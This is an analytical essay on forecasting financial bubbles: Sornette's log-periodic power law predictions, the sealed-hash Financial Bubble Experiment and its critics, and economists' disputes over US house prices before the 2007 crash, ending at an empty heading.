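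Zhou and Sornette had tested the method on past data before publishing. For successive dates from January 2001 onwards, they fitted the curve to earlier prices and checked whether it predicted the direction of the market up to November 2002. It was right 53 per cent of the time one day ahead, about 75 per cent of the time at 20 to 70 days, and more than 90 per cent beyond 120 days. A rule that always predicted a fall would also have scored well, and they attributed the last figure entirely to the market's downward trend rather than to the model.

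They regarded the 75 per cent as real predictive power, but the same trend must have raised that figure too. They had also chosen the six-oscillation curve after seeing prices up to August 2002, so the simulated forecasts for 2001 have look-ahead bias. A simulated trading rule earned about twice as much return per unit of risk as a permanent bet on falling prices. This is a better comparison than the success rate, though look-ahead bias affects it too.

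Johansen and Sornette's own scoring can also be applied to the American failure. If the predicted outcome has a 95 per cent chance under the model and a 5 per cent chance under its rivals, a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the model by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A success multiplies them by 19, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged. This assumes that both forecasts test the same theory, which Johansen would not have accepted.

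### Johansen's objections and the reply

In February 2003, before the outcome was known, Johansen objected in *Comment on recent claims by Sornette and Zhou* to using his Nikkei analysis to support the American forecast. The Nikkei fit used nine years of data and the American one only two. The rhythm parameter ω was about 5 for Japan and 10 for the United States. Sornette and Zhou had also dropped several restrictions on acceptable fits, including limits on the exponent m and ω. From more than thirty earlier cases, mostly bubbles, Johansen put ω at 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, which places the American value about two and a half standard deviations above that figure.

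Sornette and Zhou replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent: Clarifications*. They attributed the doubling of ω to two oscillations present in both markets, one twice as fast as the other, with a different one dominant in each market. They preferred looser limits on the parameters while the subject was young, to "let the data speak". Both answers are possible, but they make the model harder to refute, because a fit with either oscillation and almost any exponent now counts as an antibubble.

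They were much more definite about the forecast itself. They stood by the predicted descent and asked readers to judge it over the whole period from August 2002 to summer 2004. This was a fair test, and the forecast failed it. They also claimed to have correctly predicted a recovery up to the end of 2002, and blamed the fall in early 2003 on the approaching war in Iraq. But the index ended 2002 at 880, below its level of 941 on the last trading day in their original data. The only recovery was from the October low, which they had not predicted.

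### Alive in pounds, dead in dollars

Zhou and Sornette designed the most careful test in the series themselves. In 2003, before most of the data existed, they set out in the first version of *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* how they would decide whether the antibubble had ended. They took the curve fitted up to 15 August 2003 and simulated many six-month continuations, some following the curve with added noise and others following random walks that ended at levels from 800 to 1,200. They would then refit the curve to the real prices up to February 2004 and see which group's parameters the new ones resembled. The real index rose by about 16 per cent over those months, and the parameters resembled those from the random walks. Zhou and Sornette concluded that, contrary to their forecast, the antibubble had apparently ended in the United States.

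They then suggested that the falling dollar and the Federal Reserve's low interest rates might be hiding the pattern, and repeated the fit with the index priced in pounds, euros, Canadian dollars, Hong Kong dollars, yen, gold and silver. They found the fits in pounds and euros much more convincing than the one in dollars, and those in yen and silver worse. They concluded that the antibubble was continuing in pounds, euros and gold, but their fits hardly support such a sharp division between these units and the others.

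| Typical error of the fit, August 2000 to July 2004 | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Euros | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Gold | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| US dollars | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The second-order formula fits the S&P 500 better in dollars than in euros or gold, while the first-order formula fits it only slightly better in gold than in dollars. The forecast of a plunge is still wrong when the index is measured in euros, pounds or gold, since in each of these it was some 5 to 10 per cent higher in the first half of 2004 than in early January 2003.

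The choice of currency came after the prices, so the good fits in pounds and euros are accommodation. Their extrapolations can still be tested, because Zhou and Sornette printed the parameters. The second-order formula is

ln p = A + (Bτ^m + Cτ^m cos θ) / √(1 + (τ/Δ)^(2m))

where τ is the number of days since the antibubble began, Δ is the time at which the rhythm changes, and θ is an angle that grows with time. A cosine is never larger than 1, so the parameters set a ceiling on the price for any date. For the end of 2005 the ceiling is about 550 in pounds and 850 in euros. The actual values were about 725 and 1,060, so both versions failed.

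### The second-order forecast of 2005

Zhou and Sornette stopped their monthly forecast updates in December 2004. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, they acknowledged that their projections for the American market "have not been verified", though they still considered them good from a foreign investor's point of view. They had first blamed the failure on considering only herding, so they now added interest rates, exchange rates and measures of volatility to the curve. To their surprise, they preferred the second-order formula without these additions, which undercut their explanation for the failure of 2003.

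The comparison was somewhat biased. A model with five economic factors had a typical error of 4.1 per cent, against 4.4 per cent for the second-order formula on what they described as the same data. They rejected the five-factor model because its economic factors were so large that the herding part of the curve had to rise over time. Overfitting may have been a sensible worry, but rejecting the model for this reason also assumed that herding was the main force, which was the point in dispute.

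Zhou and Sornette's formal tests compared the formula only with models with a single factor. The tests also treated the daily errors as independent, although Zhou and Sornette had called such tests "very dangerous" for prices. In their earlier study of the antibubble's end, the second-order formula had seemed almost certainly better on daily data. But when they allowed for errors that persist for up to a month, the probability of so large an improvement by chance was 11 per cent.

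From the new fit they concluded that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery". They gave no level or date, but the printed parameters imply a level. With m = 1.32 and Δ = 545 days, the curve settles into swings around 960 and cannot exceed about 1,150 from March 2005 onwards. The S&P 500 was already at 1,184 on the last day of their data. It briefly fell below 1,150 in April 2005, ended the year at 1,248, and rose to 1,565 in October 2007.

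## The Financial Bubble Experiment and its sealed forecasts

Sornette's forecasts for Japan and the United States came one at a time and without probabilities. On 10 July 2009 his research group, by then at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, posted a forecast with probabilities for the Shanghai stock index. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) reports that the group gave a 60 per cent chance that the bubble would end between 17 and 27 July, and an 80 per cent chance between 10 July and 10 August. The index peaked on 4 August, inside only the wider window, and fell by 23 per cent by the end of the month, which made this a good public forecast. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) also describes a 2007 forecast for China, but the group made it at a hedge-fund conference, so readers have to rely on the group's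 own account of what was forecast.

In September 2009, MIT Technology Review (2009) raised the worry that if such forecasts proved reliable, investors would act on them and cause the predicted crashes. Two months later the group began the Financial Bubble Experiment, in which it kept each forecast secret for about six months.

### Sealing a forecast

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, set out to test two hypotheses. The first was that researchers can recognize a bubble before it ends, and the second was that they can forecast its end better than chance. They argued that only forecasts made in advance could settle this. They gave liability, ethics and speculation as their reasons for secrecy. The procedure had five steps:

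1. Each week, scan thousands of price series and fit the LPPL curve to many stretches of each.
2. For the best candidates, fit the curve again to ten artificial versions of the data with similar errors. The middle 60 per cent of the resulting critical times form a narrow window for the end of the bubble, and the middle 90 per cent form a wide one.
3. Write the forecast up as a document and compute its digital fingerprint, or hash.
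4. Post the hash, but not the document, on a public archive that records the date.
5. About six months later, publish the document and assess the forecast.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the functions the group used, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that matches a given string, so anyone who downloads the forecast later can compute its hash and confirm that it hasn't changed. At first the group used only MD5, an older function, and researchers already knew how to make two different documents with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest forecaster could have used this to prepare one document predicting a rise and another predicting a fall. The group added SHA hashes four days later.

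A matching hash proves that the document existed by the date on the archive, but it doesn't show what else the forecaster sealed. Suppose a forecaster writes eight documents, one for each combination of rises and falls in three markets, and posts the eight hashes in different places. One document is certain to be right. If the forecaster publishes only that one, its hash will match and all three of its predictions will be correct. Readers can detect this only if the forecaster announces the number of sealed documents at the start, so that they can ask to see the other seven.

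Sornette and colleagues handled their sealed forecasts properly. They listed the hashes in one archived document whose earlier versions stayed public, promised to reveal every forecast, and stated that they were running no similar experiment elsewhere. They did not define success, but acknowledged that a precise definition would have been desirable and left it for later work.

### Four assets, November 2009 to May 2010

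The group posted hashes for three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth, for cotton, on 23 December. It revealed all four on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa (Brazilian shares) | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | Growth gave way to a plateau; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wide window |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro-area corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year in August and September 2009 |
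| Gold, in dollars | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sep 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days, starting in the narrow window |
| Cotton futures, in dollars | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, starting in the narrow window, then rebounded |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes. They accepted that the bond index had changed one to two months before they published, and its largest fall in the following six months was only 0.7 per cent. They called cotton a partial success or failure, because the price had fallen at about the right time but their measures still showed a bubble. ETH Zurich was less careful in its press release, also titled *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), which announced that all four assets had shown a clear change of regime. Its list of results also gave the wide windows a probability of 95 per cent,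 although the original report gives 90.

The group relied on three measures of a change of regime: the largest fall in price, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. It calculated the growth rate over periods of 120 and 180 days centred on each date, which are too long to show whether growth stopped inside Brazil's 34-day narrow window. The group also applied a "bubble index" that it had developed after making the forecasts, and reported that with this index it would not have chosen the bond forecast. The index may have been a real improvement, but its results on these four assets were a fit to past data rather than a test made in advance.

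The choice of measure also affects which forecasts succeeded. If the end of a bubble means a fall of more than 10 per cent starting in the narrow window, the two successes out of four are gold and cotton. If it means that growth stops, they are gold and Brazil.

### What a guesser would have scored

All four wide windows opened before the group posted the hashes, and the window for gold ran until four months after the results came out. That closing date is odd because, according to the report, the group kept only critical times within six months of the data. The fairest benchmark is a forecaster who knows nothing and thinks the bubble is equally likely to end on any day between the posting and 3 May. This forecaster would put a window's chance of success at the share of those days it covers.

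| Asset | Narrow window | Wide window |
|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa | 15% | 25% |
| Corporate bonds | 42% | 55% |
| Gold | 62% | 100% |
| Cotton | 58% | 82% |

The columns add up to 1.8 expected successes out of four for the narrow windows and 2.6 for the wide ones, so the group's two successes are about what guessing would produce.

The four results differ in how informative they are. The forecast gave gold's narrow window a probability of 60 per cent, and a guesser would have given it 62, so its success is not evidence for the method. Brazil's result has a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of the method (0.60/0.15). But the cotton forecast gave only a 5 per cent chance that the bubble would last beyond 9 April 2010, and by the group's own index it was still going at the end of that month. If a guesser had put that chance at 20 per cent, the Bayes factor would be 1/4, which would cancel Brazil's.

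The falls were ordinary in size. A price that follows a random walk with no trend has about a 70 per cent chance of dropping at least 11 per cent from some peak within six months if its volatility is 20 per cent a year, and about an 85 per cent chance if its volatility is 25 per cent. Sornette and colleagues noted that cotton's fall was comparable to others in the previous year.

### Seven assets, then 27

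In the second round, volume II of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), the group sealed seven diagnoses in one document and stated the number in advance. The group named cotton, gold and oil, all priced in Swiss francs, as bubbles without giving an end date, and gave time windows for the end of the other four.

| Asset | 60% window, 2010 | 90% window, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 June to 5 July | 16 May to 22 July |
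| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 June to 4 August | 23 May to 16 September |
| Nasdaq Composite (American shares) | 5 July to 12 August | 28 May to 19 August |
| FTSE EPRA US (American property companies) | 18 May to 16 July | 13 May to 22 August |

The forecasts carry the date 12 May, but the group uploaded the hash on 31 May, after all four wide windows had opened. The archive therefore can't show that the group made the forecasts before share prices fell sharply that month. The group published its verdicts on its own website rather than in the archived document. The Nasdaq had peaked at 2,530 on 23 April, and it fell to a low of 2,092 on 2 July, three days before the narrow window opened. By 1 November, when the group revealed the forecasts, the index had climbed back to about 2,505. A bubble ending in July or August is hard to see in those figures.

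The third round was much larger. In volume III of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) used data up to 10 November 2010 to identify 27 bubbles, and gave windows for when 25 of them would end. They uploaded the hash on 12 November and revealed the list on 2 May 2011. The 25 were thirteen funds or indexes (mostly of shares), five individual shares, six commodities, and the Australian dollar against the US dollar. They gave no end date for the other two, Argentina's Merval index and the US retailer AutoZone.

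Woodard and colleagues gave each forecast a score of +1, 0 or −1, which they described as "somewhat subjective". Of the 27 bubble diagnoses, 24 scored +1 and none scored −1. At least 15 of the 25 end dates scored +1, at least five scored 0, and at least three scored −1. This record looks far better than the first round's.

But most of the successes came from a single event. As Woodard and colleagues pointed out, about 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November. Jakarta's share index and three American companies (F5 Networks, Starbucks and United Rentals) did not, and their four end dates scored +1, 0, −1 and −1 in some order. Twenty-three of the wide windows had also opened by 10 November, so some of what the group forecast may already have been under way when it uploaded the hash. Predicting a correction in everything that had risen quickly that autumn would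 have worked about as well.

Many of the bubbles that supposedly ended kept growing. The end date for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, scored +1, yet by the end of April 2011 the index was about a tenth higher than on 10 November. Silver's narrow window was 13 to 18 November, but its price in Swiss francs then rose by more than half by the end of April, and this scored 0 rather than −1. Cotton fell sharply in mid-November, as the group had forecast, and scored +1, but its price rose from about $1.50 a pound before that fall to more than $2 by March. These were reasonable forecasts of a correction, which investors can make money from, but they are weaker evidence for a theory about how bubbles end.

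### Borner's criticism

Silvio Borner, an economist at Basel University, said in Swissinfo's article *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* that the recent financial crisis had discredited the view that markets are simply random. But he found Sornette's claims "quite daring", particularly a remark that the textbooks might have to be rewritten. He said that if Sornette could really predict bubbles, he would advise him to give up being a professor and become the richest man in the world. Borner thought the hard part was timing, because an investor who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything.

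Sornette did not answer Borner directly, but elsewhere in the article he said that if an investor can diagnose a bubble, "predicting the ultimate end point might be secondary". He also complained that many people had an interest in ignoring his work.

Cotton, which was on the group's list in all three rounds, supports both men's views. It cost about 75 cents a pound when the group first named it in December 2009. An investor who bet on a fall because of the diagnosis and held the position would have faced ruin by early 2011, as Borner warned. An investor who bought instead could have nearly tripled the money, but only by selling in time.

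### How precisely prices can fix the date

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, explain why the timing is so hard to predict. They call a model sloppy if large changes in some combinations of its parameters hardly affect the fit. In the LPPL curve, the critical time is one of the parameters most prone to this problem. Shifting the timing of the oscillations can offset most of the effect of a later critical time, leaving the squared errors almost the same. Small changes in the data can therefore move the estimated date a long way. This explains why adding or deleting a single price sometimes changes whether the method detects a bubble.

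They then tested the method under favourable conditions, on 1,000 artificial series generated from a true LPPL curve with noise resembling that of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. About 60 trading days before the end, the average estimate of the end date was correct. But a forecaster has only one series, and the estimate from a single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, a 95 per cent range therefore runs from that day to 120 days later.

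Brée and colleagues concluded that published windows were probably too narrow, but they understated the problem. They gave an 80 per cent window as one-third of the remaining time on either side of the estimate. For normally distributed errors with the standard deviation they used, it should be nearly two-thirds. The third-round windows of the Financial Bubble Experiment, published a few months later, were however about as wide as they would need to be, or wider, if real prices followed the curve exactly apart from well-behaved noise.

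In 2013 Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette made the best fit much easier to find by splitting the cosine into a sine and a cosine. This can't make the date less uncertain, though, because the prices contain so little information about it.

### Tests on earlier crashes

The economist James Feigenbaum had raised a related problem in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001). He accepted that the S&P 500 had followed an LPPL curve before the crash of October 1987, but asked whether this could be a coincidence. To guard against a spurious regression, he tested day-to-day changes in the logarithm of the index. The oscillations were statistically significant over the whole period from 1980 to 1987, but not when he left out the last year before the crash. Without that year, the best-fitting curve put the crash in June 1986. He also found that the curve fitted well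 before a fall of less than 1 per cent in 1985.

Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) that leaving out the data nearest the crash discards the signal, since the acceleration is strongest there. They also admitted that they had not yet stated a precise forecasting method. In a rejoinder, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum pointed out that the years he had kept covered most of the supposed pattern. Sornette and Johansen are right that their theory implies a weak early signal. But a forecaster in 1986 would not have known that the informative year was still to come, and the curve would have given a date more than a year too early.

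Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, used a fixed rule to identify crashes in the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008. They counted a peak as the start of a crash if the index had not been higher in the previous 262 weekdays and then fell by at least 25 per cent within 60 weekdays. This gave 11 crashes. Johansen and Sornette had proposed that a bubble about to crash would have m between roughly 0.15 and 0.51 and ω between roughly 4.8 and 7.9, where m and ω are parameters of the model. Only seven of the 11 fits fell within both ranges.

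Brée and Joseph also found that Johansen and Sornette, who had studied eight Hang Seng crashes up to 1997, had left out one in 1981 that met their selection rule. For four of the eight, Johansen and Sornette had started the data later than the preceding low, once by more than three years. Some of these choices were sensible in hindsight, for instance where prices had long been flat, but nobody could have made them all in real time. In 18 of the 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette published for various markets, the curve slopes down in places. Under their theory it never should, because the expected rise must always make up for the risk of a crash.

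Forcing the curve never to slope down still gives poor forecasts. Brée and Joseph cite a study by Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister that applied this constraint and a limit on ω to the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. The method gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 cases in which a crash followed within a year. Brée and Joseph did find one encouraging result, a fit to the Hang Seng's rise from 2003 that put the end one day after the peak of October 2007. But they had ended the data at that peak, which a forecaster could not have done.

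The most favourable independent test is *The timing of the popping* (Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren, 2016), which found mostly accurate end dates for a selection of historical bubbles, but the results depended heavily on when the forecast was made. The paper also criticizes earlier studies for presenting only successes, and proposes treating the critical time as the start of a period in which bad news can burst the bubble. This may describe crashes more realistically, but it makes the forecasts harder to refute unless the forecaster also states when the period ends.

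### A good fit and a useless date

*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (November 2026) shows that a close fit proves little. Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan fitted the LPPL curve to simulated data from communication networks. R-squared was 1.000 on a smooth power law without oscillations and 0.996 on an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. A reader who judged by R-squared would trust the critical time in both cases, although an S-shaped curve has no collapse to predict.

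They also simulated 12 network collapses caused by overloading, and LPPL gave no reliable warning of any of them. A machine-learning classifier trained on earlier collapses warned of all 12. However, the LPPL curve did not fit these collapses well (the median R-squared was 0.63), so a careful user would have had some reason to doubt its results. Stock markets might also contain the pattern that these simulated networks lacked.

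When the data followed an LPPL curve, the method predicted the critical time to within about six steps, 400 steps in advance. This is far better than Brée and colleagues' result, probably because their noise persisted from one day to the next, as it does in share prices. Jeevanige and colleagues recommend trusting a date only if the data contain at least three full oscillations and pass several statistical checks. Their combined test rejected all the artificial series without a genuine pattern, but counting oscillations alone wrongly accepted 85 per cent of the smooth power laws. Zhou and Sornette's British house prices, with two or three oscillations in ten years, would have been borderline even on the count.

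### Shanghai in 2015 and more recent work

Shanghai's main index rose by 60 per cent between the end of 2014 and 12 June 2015, then fell by more than 43 per cent by 26 August, according to *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019). That paper fitted the curve after the crash. Sornette's group had diagnosed a bubble on its public website before the crash, and described this in a paper that *Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes* (2019) cites as a "real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis". A public diagnosis made beforehand is evidence for the method, but judging how strong that evidence is would also require the website's diagnoses for markets that did not crash, which a post-mortem on one crash doesn't provide.

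Recent studies still mostly test models on past data. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* fitted the curve to bubbles in Tehran in 2020 and 2023 and argued that data from before each crash would have been enough to anticipate it. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, combined LPPL with measures of news coverage and investor mood, and reported a return of 34 per cent a year in a backtest on American shares from 2018 to 2024. They also used LPPL to help label the bubbles in their training data, so the model's success at recognizing bubbles partly reflects agreement with LPPL.

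## Economists' forecasts of house prices before and after the 2007 crash

Most economists who studied American house prices between 2003 and 2005 did not expect a national fall. Prices peaked in 2006 and fell by about 30 per cent over the next three years. These economists mostly asked whether prices were too high, which they judged by comparing prices with incomes, rents or the yearly cost of owning a home. Unlike the physicists who forecast the 2006 peak, they mostly did not try to predict when prices would turn.

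### Prices and incomes

Case and Shiller (2003), in *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?*, compared house prices with income per person in every state, using quarterly data from 1985 to 2002. In most states the two rose together, and income alone seemed to explain prices. The R-squared for Wisconsin was 0.99, though a high R-squared is weaker evidence when both series rise steadily. In eight states, including California, Massachusetts and New York, the ratio of price to income swung widely. Income explained only 45 per cent of the variation in Connecticut's prices.

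For these eight states, Case and Shiller added employment, mortgage rates, housing starts and other variables. They estimated the equations on data through 1999 and forecast prices from 2000 to late 2002. Actual prices were well above the forecasts in every state except Hawaii, so they could not rule out a bubble. But forecasts can be too low either because prices no longer follow the factors that normally determine them or because the equations are poor, and this test doesn't show which.

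They also surveyed about 700 recent buyers in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Boston and Milwaukee. On average, buyers expected prices to rise by 12 to 16 per cent a year for ten years. Even at 12 per cent, the price of a house would triple in that time. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Christopher Mayer noted that the median answers were much lower, at about 5 per cent in Milwaukee and 7 or 8 per cent in some of the other cities.

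Case and Shiller expected house prices to stall soon and to decline in some cities. Judging from the historical record, they thought a nationwide fall in real prices was unlikely, and they did not expect local falls to coincide. Prices did fall in some cities, but real prices also fell nationwide. Some of the worst falls came in states where the ratio of house prices to income had been steady. The ratio had varied less in Nevada than in Pennsylvania, yet prices in Las Vegas later fell by more than half.

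### Cheaper mortgages and an "equilibrium" price

McCarthy and Peach (2004), in *Are Home Prices the Next “Bubble”?*, objected that the ratio of price to income ignores interest rates. Mortgage rates fell from about 10 per cent in 1990 to 5.75 per cent in 2003, while the median family's income rose by half. Together these changes increased that family's maximum loan by nearly 130 per cent, but house prices rose by only 72 per cent.

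The arithmetic is correct, but much of the fall in rates reflected lower inflation. The real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation, had fallen much less. When inflation is low, a fixed monthly payment starts lower but stays a burden for longer, because the borrower's wages take longer to outgrow it.

McCarthy and Peach also used data from 1981 to 2003 to estimate how the equilibrium price of houses depended on household consumption, the housing stock and the cost of owning. In their model, a 1 per cent rise in consumption relative to the housing stock raised the equilibrium price by 3.2 per cent. Actual prices were below the equilibrium price, which suggested that houses were, if anything, underpriced. But the data included eight years of the boom, so the boom itself affected the estimate of the equilibrium price. McCarthy and Peach had also forced two of the coefficients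 to be equal in size, because they considered the unrestricted estimates unreasonably large.

In June 2004, two years before the peak, the New York Fed publicized economists' conclusions that there was no housing bubble and no basis for concern about a severe national fall in prices (*Economic Policy Review*, 2004). They accepted that prices might fall along the coasts, but thought this unlikely to cause a recession. Real prices had dropped by only about 5 per cent in each of two earlier periods of weakness, the early 1980s and the early 1990s, but two mild declines were very little evidence about how bad a third could be.

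### One percentage point of expected growth

Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai (2005), in *Assessing High House Prices*, used a more complete measure, the user cost of housing. This is the yearly cost of owning a home for each dollar of its price:

u = r + ω − τ(r_m + ω) + δ − g + γ

Here r is the interest an owner could have earned elsewhere, ω the property tax rate, τ the income tax rate, r_m the mortgage rate, δ the cost of maintenance, g the expected growth in the price, and γ an allowance for risk. The term with τ appears because American owners can deduct mortgage interest and property tax from their taxable income. If owning and renting cost the same, a year's rent equals u times the price, so the fair ratio of price to rent is 1/u.

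In their example r is 4.5 per cent, ω is 1.5, τ is 25, r_m is 5.5, δ is 2.5, g is 3.8 and γ is 2.0. That gives 4.5 + 1.5 − 1.75 + 2.5 − 3.8 + 2.0 = 4.95, or about 5 per cent. The fair price is then 20 years' rent, so a home that rents for $12,000 a year is worth $240,000.

Nobody can observe g, and changing it alone gives very different answers for the same home.

| Expected price growth a year | User cost | Fair price | A price of $240,000 is |
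|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 4.0% | $300,000 | 20% too low |
| 3.8% | 5.0% | $240,000 | fair |
| 2.8% | 6.0% | $200,000 | 20% too high |
| 2.0% (inflation only) | 6.8% | $176,000 | 36% too high |
| 0% | 8.8% | $136,000 | 76% too high |

Himmelberg and colleagues calculated user costs for 46 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2004. For expected growth, g, they used each area's average real growth from 1940 to 2000. They compared the cost of owning with rent, relative to each area's 25-year average. In San Jose, California, the ratio of price to rent in 2004 was 62 per cent above average, but the user cost had fallen from an average of 3.3 per cent to 2.0. Multiplying 1.62 by 2.0/3.3 gives 0.98, so houses looked normally priced. If expected growth was one percentage point lower throughout, the user cost becomes 4.3 per cent on average and 3.0 in 2004, the result is 1.13, and San Jose looks 13 per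 cent overvalued.

Himmelberg and colleagues found "little evidence of a housing bubble" at the end of 2004, although a few cities, such as Miami and San Diego, looked somewhat expensive. They pointed out that their measure had shown high valuations in several cities before prices fell around 1990. But their data covered only two booms, and they already knew how the first had ended.

They warned that prices could fall if real interest rates rose or the economy weakened, but the rise in rates does not explain the later fall. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by just under one percentage point between the end of 2004 and mid-2006. In their example, a rise of that size would lower the fair price by about 12 per cent, and yields had dropped again before most of the fall in prices. The extra price growth of 2005 and 2006, which came after their data ended, does not explain it either,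 because prices fell well below their level at the end of 2004. At its low in early 2012, the Case-Shiller national index was about a sixth below that level, and about 30 per cent below after inflation.

### Economists who expected a fall

Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington called the rise in house prices a bubble in 2002. Since 1995 prices had risen nearly 30 per cent after inflation, while rents had risen about 10 per cent. A record share of rental homes stood empty, which made a surge in rents unlikely. CEPR's *The Run-Up in Home Prices* warned that the bubble's eventual deflation could be extremely harmful. Baker (2004) disputed McCarthy and Peach's analysis in *Too Much Bubbly at the Fed?* while prices were still rising.

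Baker was right about the fall and the damage, but prices first rose for another four years. Without adjusting for inflation, the national index never fell back to its August 2002 level. After adjusting for inflation, its 2012 low was about 15 per cent below that level. Someone who sold in 2002 and rented for ten years would have gained much less than the size of the crash suggests.

Robert Shiller became more pessimistic after the 2003 paper. By 2005 he was suggesting that real house prices might fall by half over the next decade. They fell by about a third from their mid-2005 level, then partly recovered. His forecast was too gloomy, but at the low point it was much closer than a forecast of no change.

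Paul Krugman argued in August 2005 that housing bubbles could form only where building was difficult, mainly along the coasts. Inland, he wrote, builders would meet any extra demand, so a bubble couldn't "even get started". Yet Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land and new construction, had among the most extreme booms and busts in the country.

### Why competent economists disagreed

Gerardi, Foote and Willen, in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), reviewed what economists had written during the boom. They found some pessimists and some optimists, but the most common position was to make no firm prediction at all. Several disputes made the evidence hard to read:

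- Price indexes disagreed. Between early 1997 and early 2005, real prices rose by 72 per cent on the Case-Shiller index and by 41 per cent on the government's index. An index that adjusted for the improving quality of new houses showed a smaller rise.
- Rented homes differ from owned ones, so a ratio of price to rent may compare different kinds of property. Margaret Hwang Smith and Gary Smith matched similar homes in ten areas and found only one, San Mateo County in California, clearly overpriced.
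- Economists disagreed about whether real or nominal interest rates should matter.
- An unusual ratio could mean that prices were wrong, or that the normal ratio had changed.

Standard finance theory also made economists cautious. If everyone could see that houses were overpriced, investors could profit by betting on a fall, and their bets would bring prices down at once. An economist who claimed to see a bubble therefore had to explain why investors had not already taken that profit.

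Even economists who found prices high hedged their forecasts heavily. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin calculated that yearly rent had fallen from at least 5 per cent of a home's price before 1995 to 3.5 per cent by the end of 2006. They wrote that if the ratio returned to 5 per cent by mid-2012, prices might fall by 3 per cent a year. That would be a total fall of about 15 per cent, roughly half the actual fall. Theirs is one of the few statements from the period that gave both a rate and an end date.

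Gerardi and colleagues concluded that the optimists had been wrong but not unreasonable. That seems fair to the economists, but it isn't a defense of their models. McCarthy and Peach's estimate of the equilibrium price was above the actual price shortly before one of the largest falls on record, which is strong evidence against their method.

The crash is weaker evidence about which pessimist had the best model. Suppose each pessimist's model gave a 50 per cent chance of a large national fall within ten years, and the optimists' gave 5 per cent. The crash would then multiply the odds favouring each pessimist's model over the optimists' by ten, whatever its reasoning. The investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini made a fortune by assuming that prices must return to their old trend, an argument that Gerardi and colleagues say would have earned zero in an undergraduate finance exam. According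 to the figures in their review, real prices had grown by 1.4 per cent a year until 2000 and by just over 7 per cent a year for the next five years. Those rates put prices about 31 per cent above trend, so a fall of 24 per cent would have closed the gap, but the investors expected a fall of nearly 40 per cent.

Differences between cities within the boom provide a finer test of Krugman's argument. Gerardi and colleagues compared price rises in 81 cities with a measure of how easily builders could add houses. Prices tended to rise more where building was hard, as his argument implies, but the difficulty of building explained only 42 per cent of the variation from 1995 to 2005, and 30 per cent in the last three years of that period. Krugman correctly forecast a fall in prices, but his explanation accounts for part of the pattern and misses some of the most extreme cases.

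### A test for explosive growth

After the crash, economists wanted a warning that did not depend on guessing a fair price. In 2015 Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a test that looks for explosive growth in a price or a ratio. It starts from the equation

change in y this quarter = α + β × (y last quarter) + noise

together with some earlier changes in y. If β is zero, y is a random walk, possibly with a steady drift. If β is negative, y tends to return to normal. If β is positive, the further y has risen, the faster it rises. A gap of 10 points that grows by 5 per cent a quarter will double in about three and a half years.

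The test divides the estimate of β by its standard error. A single calculation on the whole record can miss a bubble, because an earlier boom and bust looks like a return to normal. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore repeat the calculation for every stretch of data that ends in the current quarter and exceeds a minimum length, and keep the largest result. To correct for this search, they run the same search on simulated random walks and set the threshold at the level that only 5 per cent of the simulated results exceed.

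On this test, a bubble begins when the result rises above the threshold and ends when it drops back below, so the end date is known only after it has passed. Unlike the LPPL curve, the equation has no critical time and does not forecast when growth will stop or how far prices will fall.

Prices can also accelerate without speculation. Suppose the user cost falls from 7 per cent to 4, by half a point a year. The fair ratio of price to rent then rises from 14.3 to 25, and its yearly growth increases from 7.7 to 12.5 per cent. A test for explosive growth could flag this as a bubble even though every price was fair.

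### The Dallas Fed's warning of 2022

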